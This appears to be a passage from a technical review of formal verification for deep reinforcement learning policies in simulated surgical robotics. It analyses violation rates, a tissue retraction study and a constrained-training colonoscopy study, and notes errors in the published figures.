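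Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the robot's computer rounds after each operation, so two nearly equal scores may swap order. A team can guard against this by requiring the safe action to outscore the others by a small margin. If the policy takes only seconds to verify, the team can also run a second, independently written verifier with little added time. A stronger remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

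### How much of the region is unsafe

A single counterexample does not show whether a policy fails in one corner of the region or in most of it. Pore and colleagues therefore added up the sizes of all the boxes in which the property failed. This gives the violation rate, the share of the checked region in which the policy breaks the property:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{volume of the inputs that break the property}}{\text{volume of the checked region}}$$

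The violation rate makes it possible to rank two policies that both fail verification, and the list of failing boxes shows where a policy needs more training. If the calculation stops with some boxes undecided, counting them as violations gives an upper bound on the rate, and counting them as safe gives a lower bound.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) examines how hard it is to calculate the violation rate exactly. It treats the input region as a very fine grid and counts the points that break the property. The exact method uses a verifier to check whether each box contains any points that break the property and any that satisfy it. If either kind is missing, the box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in half. In the paper's worked example, a network with two inputs breaks the property at 8,951 of 10,201 grid points,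 a violation rate of 87.7%.

Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. Exact counting soon becomes too slow in practice. They compare it with their approximate method, CountingProVe, on small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and on the ACAS Xu networks. The table gives four of their twelve cases.

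| Network | Inputs | Exact count | CountingProVe estimate | Time for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 2 | 20.78%, after 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
| Small network | 5 | No result in 24 hours | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 minutes |
| Small network | 10 | No result in 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | No result in 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |

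CountingProVe repeatedly cuts the region in two and keeps one side at random. It places each cut so that about half of the violating points it has sampled lie on each side. When the remaining box is small enough, it counts the violating points there exactly and scales the count up to the whole region.

Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and the policy violates the property for inputs from 0 to 0.4. A cut at 0.2 puts half of the violating inputs on each side. Whichever side the method keeps, it finds violating inputs with a total length of 0.2. It doubles this to account for the discarded side and gets the correct rate of 40%. A badly placed cut at 0.5 would give 80% if the method kept the left side and 0% if it kept the right. The average is still 40%, but the result of a single run could be far from the correct rate.

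To get a reliable lower bound, the method multiplies each estimate by 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number, so that the average estimate is slightly below the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a single estimate then exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The method repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all t are too high:

$$P(\text{lower bound is wrong}) \le 2^{-\beta t}$$

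With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this probability is about 0.8%. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues give a confidence of at least 99% for the resulting interval. That holds for each bound separately, but the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1.6%, so the guaranteed confidence for the interval is about 98.4%.

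Ordinary random sampling can give an estimate of this precision with much less computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 points drawn uniformly from the region are enough for a 99% confidence interval 3 percentage points wide, regardless of how many input variables the network has. A computer can run a small network on that many points in less than a second. Neither method can prove that the violation rate is zero, so a policy meant for surgery would still need an ordinary verifier.

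Rough estimates can also help during training. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) samples inputs from the region around each collision, uses them to estimate how likely similar unsafe behaviour is, and penalises the policy accordingly.

### Whether the rate is a probability

The probability that a policy violates the property can exceed the violation rate, although Pore and colleagues describe the rate as an upper bound on that probability. If a policy breaks the property in one quarter of the region and spends 60% of its steps there, the violation rate is 25%, but the policy breaks the property in 60% of its steps.

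The rate equals the probability if inputs are spread uniformly over the region. Marzari and colleagues use this reading when they explain that, of ten inputs drawn uniformly in their worked example, about eight would break the property. For other distributions, a weaker bound holds. If no part of the region comes up more than M times as often as it would under uniform sampling, then

$$P(\text{violation}) \le M \times \text{violation rate}$$

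In the example above, M is 0.6 divided by 0.25, or 2.4, and the bound gives exactly 60%.

For the retraction policy, even this weaker bound fails, because the distance input depends entirely on the two positions. The inputs that can really occur therefore form a surface with zero volume inside the seven-dimensional box. A policy could violate the property on every real input and still have a violation rate close to zero, or it could have a high rate that comes almost entirely from impossible inputs. This problem would disappear if the verified network used the two positions to calculate the distance instead of taking it as a separate input.

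A policy's actions also affect its next inputs. If it wrongly moves the tool left near the left edge, the next input is even nearer to the edge, where it may make the same mistake again. Violations can therefore move the tool further into the region where they occur. A policy can also keep the tool out of such a region, and the retraction policy rarely entered its violating region in ordinary runs.

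The rate is also per decision. If a policy has an independent 1% chance of violating the property at each step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 63%.

A proof over the whole region avoids all these difficulties because it shows that the probability of a violation there is zero under any distribution. The difference between a proved rate of zero and a rate of 0.1% therefore matters much more than the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

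### Policies that choose actions at random

A proof about scores does not cover a policy that still samples its actions at random, as PPO does in training. How often such a policy takes the unsafe action depends on the softmax function, which usually turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{y_{\text{left}}}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all actions. This probability is never zero. If "right" outscores "left" by a margin m, the formula guarantees only that

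$$P(\text{left}) \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

With a margin of 0.7, the policy may still move left in up to a third of its decisions. Lowering this bound to one in a million requires a margin of at least 13.8. A verifier can check this stronger property just as easily, by testing whether y_left + 13.8 is below y_right, but a trained network may not separate its scores so widely. Even then, the chance of at least one leftward move in 1,000 decisions near the edge could be as high as 0.1%. The induction over steps would also fail, since it requires the policy to avoid the outward move every time.

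The surgical papers do not make fully clear whether their policies still sample actions at random during operation. Pore and colleagues write that the agent selects the highest-scoring action "with some stochasticity", but their property only compares scores. Corsi and colleagues define their policy as sampling its actions, but their properties concern the action the agent selects.

Switching off random sampling produces a different controller from the one that collected the rewards in training. For example, a policy might score "stay still" highest at some position. Random sampling would soon lead it to choose another move, but without sampling the robot would stay there until something else changed the policy's input. Engineers therefore have to repeat the performance tests without random sampling.

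## Penalties in training and verification afterwards: the tissue retraction study

Pore and colleagues trained a retraction policy with a penalty for collisions and then ran a verifier on the finished network. Their 2021 study appears to be the first to apply both steps to a surgical task. The penalty removed most violations, but one property forbids moving towards the spinal column, and the policy still failed it in about a quarter of the region checked on that side.

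### The simulated operation

The task is a step in partial nephrectomy, an operation that removes a kidney tumour and leaves the rest of the kidney in place. One arm of a simulated da Vinci must move to the tumour, grasp the fat that hides it and lift the fat to a fixed position. Each training episode starts with the instrument at a random position.

The simulator, UnityFlexML, combines a game engine with software for deformable objects. Tagliabue, Pore and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Soft Tissue Simulation Environment to Learn Manipulation Tasks in Autonomous Robotic Surgery* to train RL policies on soft tissue. It represents the fat as a layer of particles and uses position-based dynamics, which moves the particles directly to positions that keep the layer's shape plausible. This is faster but less exact than calculating the forces inside the tissue.

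To make the simulated fat bend like a real material, the researchers lifted a sheet of silicone at five points, to three heights each, and recorded its shape with a depth camera. A search program then adjusted three simulation settings until the simulated shapes matched the recordings as closely as possible. The error averaged about 3 millimetres, the diameter of one simulated particle.

The simulator models grasping more crudely. When the tip comes within 2 millimetres of the fat, the fat attaches rigidly to the gripper, so a simulated grasp never slips.

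Later simulators are much faster. *FF-SRL* (2025) describes one that runs entirely on a graphics card, where a policy learns to reach deformable tissue in under two minutes, compared with over an hour in an earlier simulator. Realism remains harder to achieve, and *Learning Autonomous Surgical Irrigation and Suction with the da Vinci Research Kit* (2024) describes simulating soft tissue, fluids and cutting as a major obstacle to moving surgical policies onto real robots.

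The retraction policy receives eight numbers: the gripper state, three coordinates for the tip, three for the current target, and the distance between tip and target. The target is the tumour while the gripper is open and the lifting position once the gripper closes. At 0.5 millimetres per step, an approach of 50 millimetres along one axis takes 100 steps.

### The reward and its penalty

Let d be the distance from the tip to its current target. The reward in each step is

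$$r = \begin{cases} -kd - 0.5 - c & \text{while the gripper is open} \\ -kd - c & \text{once it has closed} \end{cases}$$

The constant k scales the distance so that kd lies between 0 and 0.5. The penalty c is 1 if the tip has left the permitted workspace or the arm touches an organ, and 0 otherwise. Without the penalty, the reward lies between −1 and −0.5 before the grasp and between −0.5 and 0 after it, so the policy gains by getting closer and by grasping. (The published formula gives the 0.5 the opposite sign, which does not produce the ranges that the authors state.)

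PPO maximises the total reward over many steps, so a policy can get a higher total reward by touching an organ than by going around it, even though the penalty of 1 for contact is twice the largest difference that distance can make in a single step. Suppose that going around the organ takes three extra steps worth −0.7 each, while the direct path touches it for one step. Ignoring the discount factor, the detour lowers the total reward by 2.1 and the contact lowers it by 1.

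A larger penalty would reverse this result, but it can cause other problems. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, 2023), a thesis by one of the retraction study's joint first authors, reviews experiments with such penalties. In one, the policy ignored the requirement when the penalty was too small and performed poorly when it was too large. In another, even leading algorithms struggled once the reward contained more than three behavioural requirements. Corsi also argues that training finds only an approximately optimal policy, so even a well-chosen penalty cannot ensure that the policy always meets a requirement.

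Pore and colleagues considered constrained RL, which limits a separate cost instead of subtracting it from the reward. They chose a penalty because constrained methods had often performed poorly in earlier work and a penalty is simple to add to a well-defined task. They used the same penalty for every limit. This avoids balancing eleven separate penalties, but it penalizes contact with the spinal column no more than crossing a less dangerous boundary.

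The penalty applies when any part of the arm touches an organ, but the verified properties concern only the position of the tip.

### Violation rates by property

After training, Pore and colleagues calculated the violation rate for each of their eleven properties in two policies, one trained with the penalty and one without. Both policies needed about 800 epochs, or training rounds, to learn the whole task. The researchers also checked the penalised policy after 400 epochs. In the table, x and z are the horizontal axes and y is height.

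| Limit | No penalty | Penalty, 400 epochs | Penalty, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x (spinal column) | 91.4% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| Approach, upper x | 7.6% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Approach, lower y | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Approach, lower z | 61.5% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Approach, upper z | 29.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, lower x | 11.3% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, upper x | 20.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
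| Lifting, lower y | 75.0% | 81.2% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, upper y | 0.0% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, lower z | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Lifting, upper z | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **27.02%** | **39.31%** | **3.07%** |

The penalty reduced the average violation rate to about a ninth of the rate without it. The unpenalised policy violated seven of the eleven limits. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.0% for five of those seven and dropped sharply for the other two, both in the approach phase.

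However, the average of 3.07% is a poor summary of the danger, because the worst remaining result is for the limit on the side of the spinal column. The average gives all eleven limits equal weight, including two that every policy in the study satisfied. If the spinal limit counted for half the score and the other ten shared the rest, the average would be 12.7%. Pore and colleagues acknowledge that some properties matter more than others and suggest weighting them in future work.

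The half-trained policy had a higher average violation rate than the policy that never received a penalty. The difference comes entirely from the lifting phase. The two policies average almost the same rate over the five approach limits, at 37.9% and 38.1%, but over the six lifting limits the half-trained policy averages 40.5% and the unpenalised one 17.8%. The likely reason is that the half-trained policy had not yet learned to lift the tissue, since the reward for that phase did not rise until around 800 epochs.

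At about 400 epochs, the penalised policy's reward was also catching up with the unpenalised policy's. The verifier found that the policy broke two of the properties throughout the regions checked. A team that watched only the reward curves might still have concluded that the penalty had worked.

### Training on only some of the limits

To see what each group of penalties contributed, Pore and colleagues trained three more policies, each with penalties for only some of the limits. Each limit belongs to exactly one of the three groups. The averages below are recalculated from the published rates.

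| Policy | Limits with a penalty | Average rate at those limits | Average rate at the others | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 4 | Approach: both x limits, lower y | 0.0% | 20.0% | 100% at upper z, approach |
| Policy 5 | Approach: both z limits; lifting: upper x | 4.8% | 25.2% | 100% at lower x, lifting |
| Policy 6 | Lifting: all except upper x | 0.3% | 27.7% | 86.7% at the spinal column |

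Each policy did much worse at the limits that carried no penalty. Pore and colleagues suggest that the policies may compensate for avoiding one limit by moving towards another. Policy 5 fits this explanation. Its training penalised the upper x limit during lifting but not the lower one, and it violated the lower limit throughout the region checked, compared with only 11.3% of the region for the policy trained without any penalties. Policy 4 fits less well, because it failed completely at the upper z limit although its training penalised neither z limit. Pore and colleagues say that these high rates need further investigation.

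The study's published table contradicts its statement that the three policies had no violations of the properties used in their training. Policy 5 violated the lower z limit for the approach in 14.3% of the region, and Policy 6 violated the lower x limit for lifting in 1.6%. Pore's doctoral thesis, *Surgical Subtask Automation for Intraluminal Procedures using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), repeats both the claim and the contradictory figures. Two of the three rows of group averages in the study's table are also mislabelled, so anyone who reuses those averages should recalculate them.

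Across the fully trained policies, including the one trained on all eleven limits, there were 22 cases in which a limit carried a penalty. The violation rate averaged 2.3% in these cases, compared with 25.0% in the 33 cases without a penalty. Penalties therefore made a large difference, bringing the rate to 0.0% in 18 of the 22 cases, but violations remained in the other four.

The ablation also casts doubt on the authors' explanation for the remaining violations near the spine. They attribute the 24.4% rate to the complex shape of the spinal column, but Policy 4 had a rate of 0.0% at the same limit, and Policy 5 had 14.0% without any penalty there. The limit may be harder to satisfy in combination with all the others, or the difference may be due to chance. Separate training runs can produce quite different networks, and the authors published only one violation rate per policy and limit,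 although they averaged their reward curves over four runs. Training several policies with each set of penalties and verifying all of them would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Where the tool goes in ordinary runs

The verifier also lists the inputs on which the policy fails. Pore and colleagues compared this list with the inputs the fully trained policy encountered in 1,000 ordinary episodes. They plotted the height of the tip against its distance from the target, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and sampled the other two coordinates at random.

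Most violations lay at heights between 0 and 0.2 and distances between 0.5 and 0.8, where the tool was low but still far from its target. In the ordinary episodes, height and distance were roughly linearly related, and the tool rarely reached the violating inputs. The authors warn that even rare encounters with these inputs could be fatal on a real robot.

A tool could end up low and far from its target if a surgeon repositioned it by hand, or if outdated preoperative images caused it to descend in the wrong place. Ordinary simulated episodes include neither event, so they provide little evidence of how often a tool would enter the violating region during an operation.

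The comparison has other limits. Pore and colleagues do not say how many episodes entered the region, and they call the violations "non-intuitive" because the randomly drawn coordinates may have contributed to them. Some of the flagged inputs may be impossible combinations of position and distance. A follow-up test could place the simulated tool at each flagged position, use the simulator to calculate the true distance, and check whether the policy still moves the wrong way.

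### The cost to the task

Safety penalties can make a policy too cautious to do its job. Pore and colleagues tested for this by starting the tool from each point of a five-by-five grid and measuring how much of the tumour a simulated camera could see at the end. The penalty had almost no effect on average exposure, which was 0.41 with it and 0.42 without it, where 1 means the whole tumour surface is visible.

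Both figures are low for a task meant to expose the tumour, mainly because the reward measures distances and does not account for what the camera shows. When the tool started near the edge where the fat attaches to its surroundings, the policy grasped the fat there and lifted it to the target position. This earned the reward for reaching the target but did not uncover the tumour. The authors planned to add exposure to the reward.

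Judged by exposure alone, the two policies were nearly interchangeable, despite their very different violation rates.

### How much the study guarantees

The verifier refuted two of the eleven properties, so for the policy as a whole, the results do not support Pore and colleagues' statement that their formal analysis "guarantees safety with high confidence".

The lifting phase comes closest to a guarantee, since all six of its limits have a violation rate of 0.0%. But the published rates are rounded to one decimal place, so a very small region could still violate a limit. The study also gives the axis and side of each property but not the numerical range of the inputs, so readers cannot tell whether the checked layer inside each limit is thick enough to keep the tool inside for a whole run, as the induction in the section on properties requires. The robot also has to approach the tissue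 before lifting it, and two properties failed in the approach phase.

The list of failing inputs is the most useful result for engineers. They could use it to guide further training and to program the robot to stop when it gets close to one of those inputs.

The proofs also do not cover most of what happens to the tissue. None of the eight inputs describes the shape of the fat, its tension or the force on it, so the policy outputs the same action at a given position whether the fat is slack or about to tear. The properties take the positions of the organs from preoperative data and deliberately exclude contact with the soft tissue around the tumour, so all eleven could hold while the instrument pressed into the kidney or tore the fat.

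### Tests on a physical robot

Pore and colleagues planned to run the verifier during operation, so that it could stop unsafe actions, and to repeat their experiments on a physical phantom, a synthetic model of the anatomy. Their group had already used a phantom in 2020, when Tagliabue and colleagues transferred an earlier retraction policy, trained without a collision penalty, to the dVRK. That phantom was a synthetic kidney under silicone fat. The simulator controlled the arm directly, with no camera feedback, and closed the real gripper whenever the simulated tip touched the simulated fat.

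The arm touched the fat and reached its final position from all 25 starting points, but it grasped and held the fat in only nine runs. In two more, it lost its grip on the way up. In the remaining 14, the robot made the lifting movement with an empty gripper. A policy can satisfy every workspace limit in such a run, because the limits depend on where the tip is, not on what it holds. The researchers attribute the failures to the simulator's simplified grasping, since a real grasp also depends on the angle of the tool and the properties of the tissue.

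The arm's average positioning error was 1.7 millimetres, more than three times the length of a single move. Even if no error exceeded 1.7 millimetres, the checked layer inside each limit would have to be 2.2 millimetres thick instead of 0.5. The largest error is normally greater than the average, so a guarantee would need an even thicker layer.

In *Learning from Demonstrations for Autonomous Soft-tissue Retraction*, Pore, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021) tested two further policies on a phantom. One learned by ordinary PPO, and the other also used recordings of an expert performing 35 retractions on the dVRK. During training, a second network learned to distinguish this policy's movements from the expert's, and the policy earned more reward the harder they were to tell apart. The reward contained no collision penalty, and the researchers did not verify either policy.

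Pore's thesis reports that average exposure on the phantom was 0.38 for ordinary PPO and 0.90 for the policy that used demonstrations. The expert had always grasped close to the tumour, which may explain much of the difference. The low exposure in the verification study was therefore probably due to a weakness in its reward rather than a limit of the task.

For ordinary PPO, the researchers manually excluded starting positions near the attached edge of the fat because a grasp there might tear it. None of the eleven verified properties covers this hazard.

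The June 2023 thesis still lists checks during operation and tests of the verified retraction method on a real robot as future work. Corsi and colleagues had meanwhile applied verification to a different task, steering an endoscope through a simulated colon. They replaced the collision penalty with constrained RL and used the verifier after training to select policies that satisfied every safety property.

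## Constrained training and the selection of verified policies

A colonoscopy examines the large bowel with a flexible endoscope that carries a camera. The tip has to pass several sharp bends, and pushing it into the soft wall can tear the bowel. *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives a perforation rate of 0.1% to 0.3% for conventional endoscopy. Corsi and colleagues trained policies to steer their simulated endoscope under a limit on contact with the wall.

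### A limit on expected cost

In constrained RL, the environment returns a cost at each step as well as a reward. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The engineers choose a limit d, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad \text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A common way to handle the limit is to combine both quantities in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

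$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as a price per unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. PPO changes the policy to increase L, and a second update changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where α is a small step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. This combination is Lagrangian PPO, the method in the colonoscopy study. (The paper prints its objective as a minimum over policies and a maximum over λ. For a reward that the policy should maximise, the two belong the other way round.)

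If λ were fixed, the method would be the same as subtracting a penalty from the reward, as in the retraction study. Adjusting λ lets engineers specify how much cost they accept, while the algorithm searches for the penalty that achieves it.

Suppose an endoscope can take a careful route with 400 steps of wall contact or a direct route with 800, where the limit is 500 and the direct route earns 2 more points before penalties. The direct route scores higher as long as the penalty for its 400 extra contact steps is less than 2 points, which means λ must be below 0.005 per step. If λ starts at 0 and α is 0.00001, each update on the direct route raises λ by 0.003, so the policy switches to the careful route after two updates. The careful route is under the limit, so λ then falls by 0.001 per update, and the direct route soon scores higher again.

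The policy that earns the highest reward within the limit takes the careful route in three episodes out of four and the direct route in the fourth. It averages exactly 500 contact steps, which satisfies the constraint even though every fourth patient gets 800.

In the colonoscopy study, the cost is 1 for each step in contact with the wall, however hard the contact is. Sliding gently along the wall for 500 steps therefore has a total cost of 500, while a single step that perforates the bowel has a cost of 1. A policy could reduce its total cost by replacing a long, gentle contact with a short, hard push.

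A limit of zero would in theory rule out all contact, because costs are never negative and so average zero only if contact has probability zero. But Corsi and colleagues consider zero impractical to reach by numerical optimisation. The algorithm also has to estimate the expected cost from a finite number of episodes.

### The simulated colonoscopy

The researchers built four colon models from public CT scans and used a biomechanical simulation to make the walls deform. The endoscope tip was a rigid 20-gram capsule, 36 millimetres long and 14 millimetres wide, with a camera. The policy received only the camera image, reduced to 16 brightness values. It could turn the capsule up, down, left or right, or keep its heading.

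Earlier controllers usually steered towards the darkest part of the image, where the colon is deepest. Corsi and colleagues argue that this draws the endoscope towards the inner wall of a bend, and that the method breaks down when the camera faces the wall. They rewarded progress instead. The policy earned 10 points for reaching the end of the colon, lost points in proportion to the remaining distance, and lost 0.01 points for touching the wall. (The published formula charges only one of the two penalties in any step, which would make contact cheaper than free movement at distances above 10 units. The accompanying text suggests that the authors added them together.)

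The experiment compares policies trained with a small contact penalty to constrained policies, which had the same reward plus a limit of 500 on the expected number of contact steps. The penalty for 500 contact steps is 5 points, half the reward for finishing.

Over ten training runs each, both methods learned the task about equally well, reaching high rewards after roughly 400 episodes. The constrained policies' average cost fell below 500 after about 300 episodes, while that of ordinary PPO stayed above 500. Both methods reached the end of every colon model in all tests.

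For the main experiment, the researchers trained 5,000 policies on the hardest colon model, each from different random starting weights. They ranked the policies by how often they reached the end in 100 consecutive trials and how rarely they hit the wall. They then verified the best 300 for each method. The paper does not make clear whether each method had its own 5,000 policies.

They wrote four properties, one for each direction. The property for "up" applies when all four squares in the top row of the image have a brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the other twelve are between 0 and 0.6. A bright row suggests that the wall is close on that side, since nearby tissue reflects more of the endoscope's light. The policy must then not turn upward, but it may choose any of the other four actions, and its choice can vary between images. This is less strict than the retraction study's comparison,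 which required one particular action to outscore the unsafe one everywhere.

The verifier, VeriNet, searched each property's input region for an image on which the policy would choose the forbidden action. The table shows how many of the 300 policies failed each property.

| Forbidden action | PPO: policies that fail | Constrained PPO: policies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Up, when the top is bright | 300 | 221 |
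| Down, when the bottom is bright | 246 | 198 |
| Left, when the left side is bright | 80 | 53 |
| Right, when the right side is bright | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that satisfy all four** | **0** | **3** |

### What the failures show about constrained training

The limit on contact reduced the number of failures for every property, although it does not refer to brightness or direction. The effect is clearest for "up", which every ordinary PPO policy failed and 79 constrained policies satisfied. For "right", the difference of six policies is small enough to be due to chance.

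Corsi and colleagues suggest that the 300 failures for "up" occurred because the policies rarely saw images with a bright top row in training. All the policies trained on the same colon, so its bends determined which walls they approached. This may also explain why far fewer policies failed the property for "left". Training on several colons, or on mirrored copies of the same one, would test this explanation.

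All three safe policies came from the constrained group, but this is weak evidence for constrained training. If both methods were equally likely to produce a safe policy, this would still happen about one time in eight. The counts for individual properties are stronger evidence.

The four properties also seem to conflict with each other. If satisfying one property were independent of satisfying the others, the published counts imply that about 10 of the 300 constrained policies should have satisfied all four, but only three did. A policy that avoids turning up may instead turn down too readily. The retraction policies showed a similar pattern when researchers penalised only some of the limits.

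These results give the number of policies that failed but not how badly each one failed. Violation rates, as in the retraction study, would show whether the 297 rejected policies were close to passing.

### Selecting by proof and by test score

All 600 policies had already been selected by test score, yet 597 failed at least one property. One PPO policy acted safely on one image but turned towards the bright wall on another that differed by 0.18 in a single square. Ordinary test runs can easily include the first image and not the second.

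Test scores also become less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Suppose each of 5,000 policies has a 5% chance of failing any given trial. The chance of a policy completing 100 trials without a failure is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so around 30 policies will have perfect scores despite being no safer than the rest. A hundred trials are also far too few to rule out a perforation rate of 0.1% to 0.3%.

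A sound verifier never passes an unsafe policy by luck, so a proof found after 5,000 attempts is as reliable as one found on the first. This holds only if the verifier itself has no errors. If a faulty verifier wrongly passed one unsafe policy in 200, a batch of 300 would contain one or two false passes on average, which is a large share when only three policies pass.

Proofs alone are not enough to select a useful policy. None of the four properties forbids keeping the current heading, so a policy that never steers satisfies them all but cannot get round a bend. Corsi and colleagues avoided such policies by ranking policies by test performance first. In three of the four colons, one of the three safe policies also took a shorter path than both ordinary PPO and an earlier method that rewarded staying in the middle of the colon.

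At a pass rate of 1%, a team has to verify 100 policies on average to find one that passes, and about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding any. Because only three of the 300 candidates passed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Training adds to the work, since the candidates were the best of a much larger group. If all 5,000 policies were constrained, about 1,700 were trained for each safe policy found, although some of the unverified policies might also have passed.

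This was practical because the network had only 16 inputs and the simulation ran on a desktop computer. The computation needed could rise quickly with more demanding requirements. If each new property halved the number of policies that passed, ten more properties would reduce the pass rate from 1% to about 1 in 100,000. The retraction study had eleven properties. A hospital that changed the camera or retrained the policy would also have to repeat the selection, since a proof applies only to the network the verifier checked.

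### What the four properties leave out

The capsule moves forward at 3 millimetres a second whichever action the policy chooses. If it is heading straight for the wall from 30 millimetres away, it will arrive in 10 seconds. At the published steering rate of 0.017 radians (about one degree) per second, it will have turned by only 10 degrees and will hit the wall almost head-on, even though the policy could obey all four properties throughout. The retraction tool, by contrast, could stay still, so a rule against outward moves could keep it inside its workspace.

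Each property requires twelve squares to be at 0.6 or below, so none applies when the whole image is bright, as it may be just before a head-on collision. They also don't apply when two neighbouring sides are bright, such as the top row and the left column.

Values between 0.6 and 0.8 fall outside both ranges, so an image with even one square at 0.7 is not covered by any of the four properties. If brightness values were spread evenly, the properties would cover about 14 of every million possible inputs. Brightness values in real images are not spread evenly, so the properties could cover a much higher share of those images. The researchers could measure this share by counting how many images from simulated runs meet the conditions of at least one property.

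Extending the range for the other twelve squares from 0.6 to 1 would close the gap, but a completely bright image would then fall under all four properties. The only action left would be to keep the current heading, which leads into the wall. The policy would need a sixth action that stops or withdraws the capsule, and a property that requires this action when the whole image is bright.

The properties also use brightness as a proxy for distance, but a wet patch of wall may reflect strongly from far away, and a nearby wall may look darker if the light points elsewhere. A simulator can measure distance directly. Tan and colleagues, for instance, score the safety of their simulated endoscope partly by how often it comes within 5 millimetres of the wall. Corsi and colleagues left changes in lighting, fluids, polyps and movements of the colon to future work, along with tests on a real robot.

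Tan and colleagues also cite the colonoscopy study and argue that such policies can still cause unsafe collisions when no human can intervene. In their method, an expert takes over during training when the policy gets stuck or acts unsafely. The algorithm penalises the policy at the start of each takeover and rewards it for choosing the actions the expert would take. This method can cover hazards that nobody has written down as a property, but it does not prove that the policy has learned to avoid them.

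### Verification during training

A team that only selects among finished policies discards the information from failed verifications, which it could use to correct a policy during training. Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*. When the policy fails verification, their method uses the counterexamples to adjust the network, much as imitation learning uses corrections from an expert. They tested it on two puzzle games, Frozen Lake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares. The method improved success rates and needed up to 70% fewer training episodes.

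The corrections would be harder to write for surgery than for a small game with known rules, where a program can work out a correct move for any position. A surgical property such as "do not turn up" rules out one action but does not determine which of the others is best. Correcting the network on one input can change its behaviour on others, so a team would have to verify the whole region again after each round of corrections.

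Another approach gives the policy more information about each failure. An ordinary cost signal is 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. It shows that one action was wrong in one situation, but not whether the policy would make the same mistake in similar situations, so the robot has to collide many times before the policy learns to avoid the whole area.

The violation rate could supply this information, but calculating it exactly is too slow to repeat throughout training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) estimates it by sampling. When the robot has an unsafe interaction, the method draws random inputs from the region around that situation and from any hand-written property regions that contain it. It runs the network on each input, calculates the share on which the policy chooses the forbidden action,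 and subtracts this share from the reward. The robot does not have to move or collide again to produce the estimate.

On ten partly trained policies for a small wheeled robot, the exact method gave an average violation rate of 76.5% and took about 2 minutes 37 seconds. Estimates from 100 samples averaged 76.0% and took about 0.05 seconds. The averages are close, but a single estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 4 percentage points at this violation rate, though using 10,000 samples took hardly any longer.

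Marchesini and colleagues trained the robot to reach targets without a map, using 11 laser distance readings, and then tested it in a new environment.

| Training method | Targets reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without any penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO with a penalty per collision | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO with the estimated violation rate as penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 |

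The violation penalty gave the lowest collision cost, while Lagrangian PPO was almost as safe but reached far fewer targets. The same constrained method did not have this drawback in the colonoscopy study, probably because Corsi and colleagues chose a generous limit of 500 contact steps so that it would not reduce the reward.

Marchesini and colleagues verified the finished navigation policies exactly and found violations under every method. The violation penalty reduced total violations over three properties by about 8% with fixed obstacles and 30% with moving ones, compared with the simple collision penalty. The 8% difference is well within the variation between training runs. The researchers say they verified the policies after training because their method gives no guarantee by itself. They leave image inputs, which most surgical policies would need, to further research.

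Hand-written properties may not cover the situations in which the robot fails. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) therefore introduces CROP, a method that generates properties during training. After each collision, CROP records the situation just before it and the action that caused it, then forbids that action within a small box around the situation. If two boxes for the same action describe similar situations, CROP merges them into one box that contains both. It uses the estimated violation rate over all the boxes as the penalty, and starts a new collection in each episode.

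Their results also show that a verified violation rate can be misleading. The team checked all the finished policies against the same five hand-written properties. Policies trained with penalties based on hand-written properties had 16% to 27% fewer violations than those trained with a simple collision penalty. In an unseen environment, however, the policies trained on hand-written properties had an average collision cost of 84.9, compared with 2.4 for the simple penalty and 1.8 for CROP. Training on a fixed list of properties improved the policies' results on that list without making them safer in a new environment. The same could happen if a surgical team used the same safety properties to train a policy and to select the final version.

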